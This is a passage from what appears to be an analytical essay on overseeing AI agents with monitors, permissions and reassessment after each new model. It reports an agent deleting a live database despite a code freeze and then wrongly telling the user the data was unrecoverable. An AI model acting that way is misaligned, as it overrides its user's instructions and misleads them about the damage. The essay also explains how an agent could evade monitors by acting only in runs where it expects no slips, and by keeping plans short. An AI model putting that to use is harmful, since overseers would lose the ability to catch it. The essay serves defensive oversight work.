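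The monitor's progress also has to be judged against the agent's. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests in which the relative strength of the agent and monitor affected how accurately the monitor detected an unassigned task. A company that adopts a new agent but keeps last year's monitor could therefore detect misbehaviour less accurately, even though neither model has got worse.

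More reliable agents trigger fewer false alarms in honest runs. Suppose a monitor flags 5% of the slips in honest work. At a 2% slip rate, these slips alone would trigger an alert in about 39% of honest 500-step runs, but at 0.2% they would do so in only 5%. The overseer could then lower the alert threshold to catch more of the steps necessary for misbehaviour without flagging more honest runs than before, but the monitor will catch more of them only if someone resets the threshold for the new agent.

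### Agents that choose when to act

The argument so far assumes that the agent's mistakes depend only on its ability. But an agent that could judge its own chances of success might act only when it expected to make no mistakes, and so gain the advantage of greater reliability without any improvement in its ability.

In the earlier case, an agent never slips in half of its runs and slips on 4% of steps in the other half. If it attempted a 40-step plan in a random run, the monitor would catch it about 52% of the time. If it could always predict which runs would be without slips and acted only in those, the chance would fall to 33%, the same as for an agent that never slips. Even if only four in five of the runs it picked were without slips, the chance would fall to 41%.

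Self-selection would also weaken the argument that an overseer would notice a general tendency across many failed attempts, because an agent that waits for good odds makes fewer attempts and a smaller share of them fail.

How well agents can judge their odds of success is unclear. They still do worse at work that calls for judgement than at coding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's November update, staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But these tasks differ greatly from predicting whether a familiar procedure will work. Repeated attempts at a METR task usually all succeeded or all failed, so an agent could learn much about its chances from knowing what kind of task it was facing.

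An overseer can test this skill by asking an agent to estimate its chance of success before ordinary jobs and comparing the estimates with the results. Accurate estimates would be a warning, but poor ones would be weaker evidence that the agent lacks the skill, because an agent that intended harm might not report what it expected. For each kind of work, it is safer to calculate the chance of detection from the tenth of the agent's runs with the fewest slips than from its average slip rate.

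### Harm in one or a few actions

Some of the most damaging accidents with agents have taken very few steps. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor testing the coding service Replit, reported that its agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent that wiped out a long experiment also did so with a single deletion.

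Smaller versions of such harm are common. ShellBench, a benchmark published in November 2026, tested agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and payments. The agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. When preparing laptop handover records, they failed to recognise and hide a confidential token in 18.6% of attempts. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. About 10% of attempts with generally correct results still broke a safety requirement, and an overseer who checked only the results would have missed those violations.

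None of these cases required intent, and an agent that intended the same outcome could cause it just as quickly. With the example's values, the monitor would flag a one-step plan only 2% of the time, and any alert after the action would come too late to stop it. Short plans may also leave little written reasoning to read. Gould and colleagues (2026) have studied tasks that AI models do without visible reasoning. The more models can do this way, the less reason overseers have to expect an agent to write out its plan before acting.

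Restricting an agent's permissions protects against this kind of harm better than detection does. Suppose only one job in 20 requires the agent to delete live data. If the overseer removes that permission from the other 19, the agent can't delete live data in 95% of jobs, whether by accident or on purpose. Improving a monitor can't offer the same protection, because the monitor has to detect the act each time, while a missing permission blocks it even when nobody understands what the agent is doing. This assumes that the restriction covers every credential the agent can find, including any that a colleague has left in a file.

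In the remaining 500 of the 10,000 jobs, the overseer can require a person to approve each deletion. If each job involves one deletion that takes two minutes to check, the approvals take about 17 hours, compared with 50 hours to review the false alarms in the earlier example.

A monitor can also do much better when it has only one kind of action to check, because it has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, even if it is no better at judging each action. A monitor that scores every step of a 500-step run needs a threshold of about 4.1 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 1% of honest runs. If it checks only one action per run, a threshold of 2.3 is enough, and it would flag one of the example's necessary steps about 29% of the time instead of 1%.

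Overseers can also make harmful actions reversible. If a database keeps deleted records for a week before erasing them, even a slow audit could catch a two-second deletion in time to undo it. Backups also help if the agent has no permission to delete them. Neither measure helps with a leaked password or a confidential file sent to the wrong person, because the overseer can't make the recipient forget it, so the agent should have access to secrets only when its job requires them.

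### What to measure again for each new model

Estimates of the slip rate go out of date quickly. If slips halve in about four months, an overseer who still assumed a 2% rate at the end of that time would expect to catch 55% of 40-step plans but would catch 45%. Reviewing the estimate only once a year would be far too infrequent.

The version number is a poor guide to when a model needs testing. AISI's results for Mythos Preview improved between two checkpoints of the same model. Developers can also finish new models more often than their public releases suggest. METR's investigation of Anthropic found three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A developer that gives such models to its own staff should repeat the tests on each one before giving it wide permissions.

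An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one agent environment and 38.1% in another. An overseer who changes an agent's tools should therefore treat the result as a new agent, even if the model is the same.

| What to measure | How to measure it | When to repeat it between models |
|---|---|---|
| Plan length (*k*) | Give the agent authorised tasks with the same structure as serious harms, and take the shortest successful run | After any change to tools or permissions |
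| Slip rate (*e*) and share of 40-step stretches without a slip | Review ordinary records for each kind of work, including the cleanest tenth of runs | After any change to the software around the agent |
| Detection rates (*u* and *v*) | Plant test plans of several lengths among real records | After any change to the monitor or to typical record length |
| False alarms | Score at least 299 honest runs by the new agent and reset the threshold | When the agent starts a new kind of work |
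| Steps taken before a stop | Send an unannounced test signal and count the agent's actions until it stops | After changes in staffing or in the agent's speed |
| Irreversible actions | List those that each job's permissions allow | Whenever permissions change |

Reassessment should start with plan length, because shorter plans reduce the advantage most and a single new tool can shorten them overnight. If the new agent writes scripts where the old one typed separate commands, the monitor may have 4 steps to check instead of 40 for the same work, unless the log records what each script did.

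A first check of the slip rate takes only 500 steps, which should again come from many different runs. At the old rate of 2%, the overseer would expect ten slips, and would see three or fewer only about 1% of the time if slips were independent. A count that low is reason enough to stop relying on the old rate, even before a larger sample gives a precise new one.

Testing detection takes longer, since limiting a blind spot to 5% requires 59 different plans without a miss. Until the results are in, the overseer can assume that the new agent never slips. Under that assumption, with *u* at 1%, the overseer has a 33% chance of catching a 40-step plan and a 4% chance of catching a 4-step one, and should set the agent's permissions accordingly.
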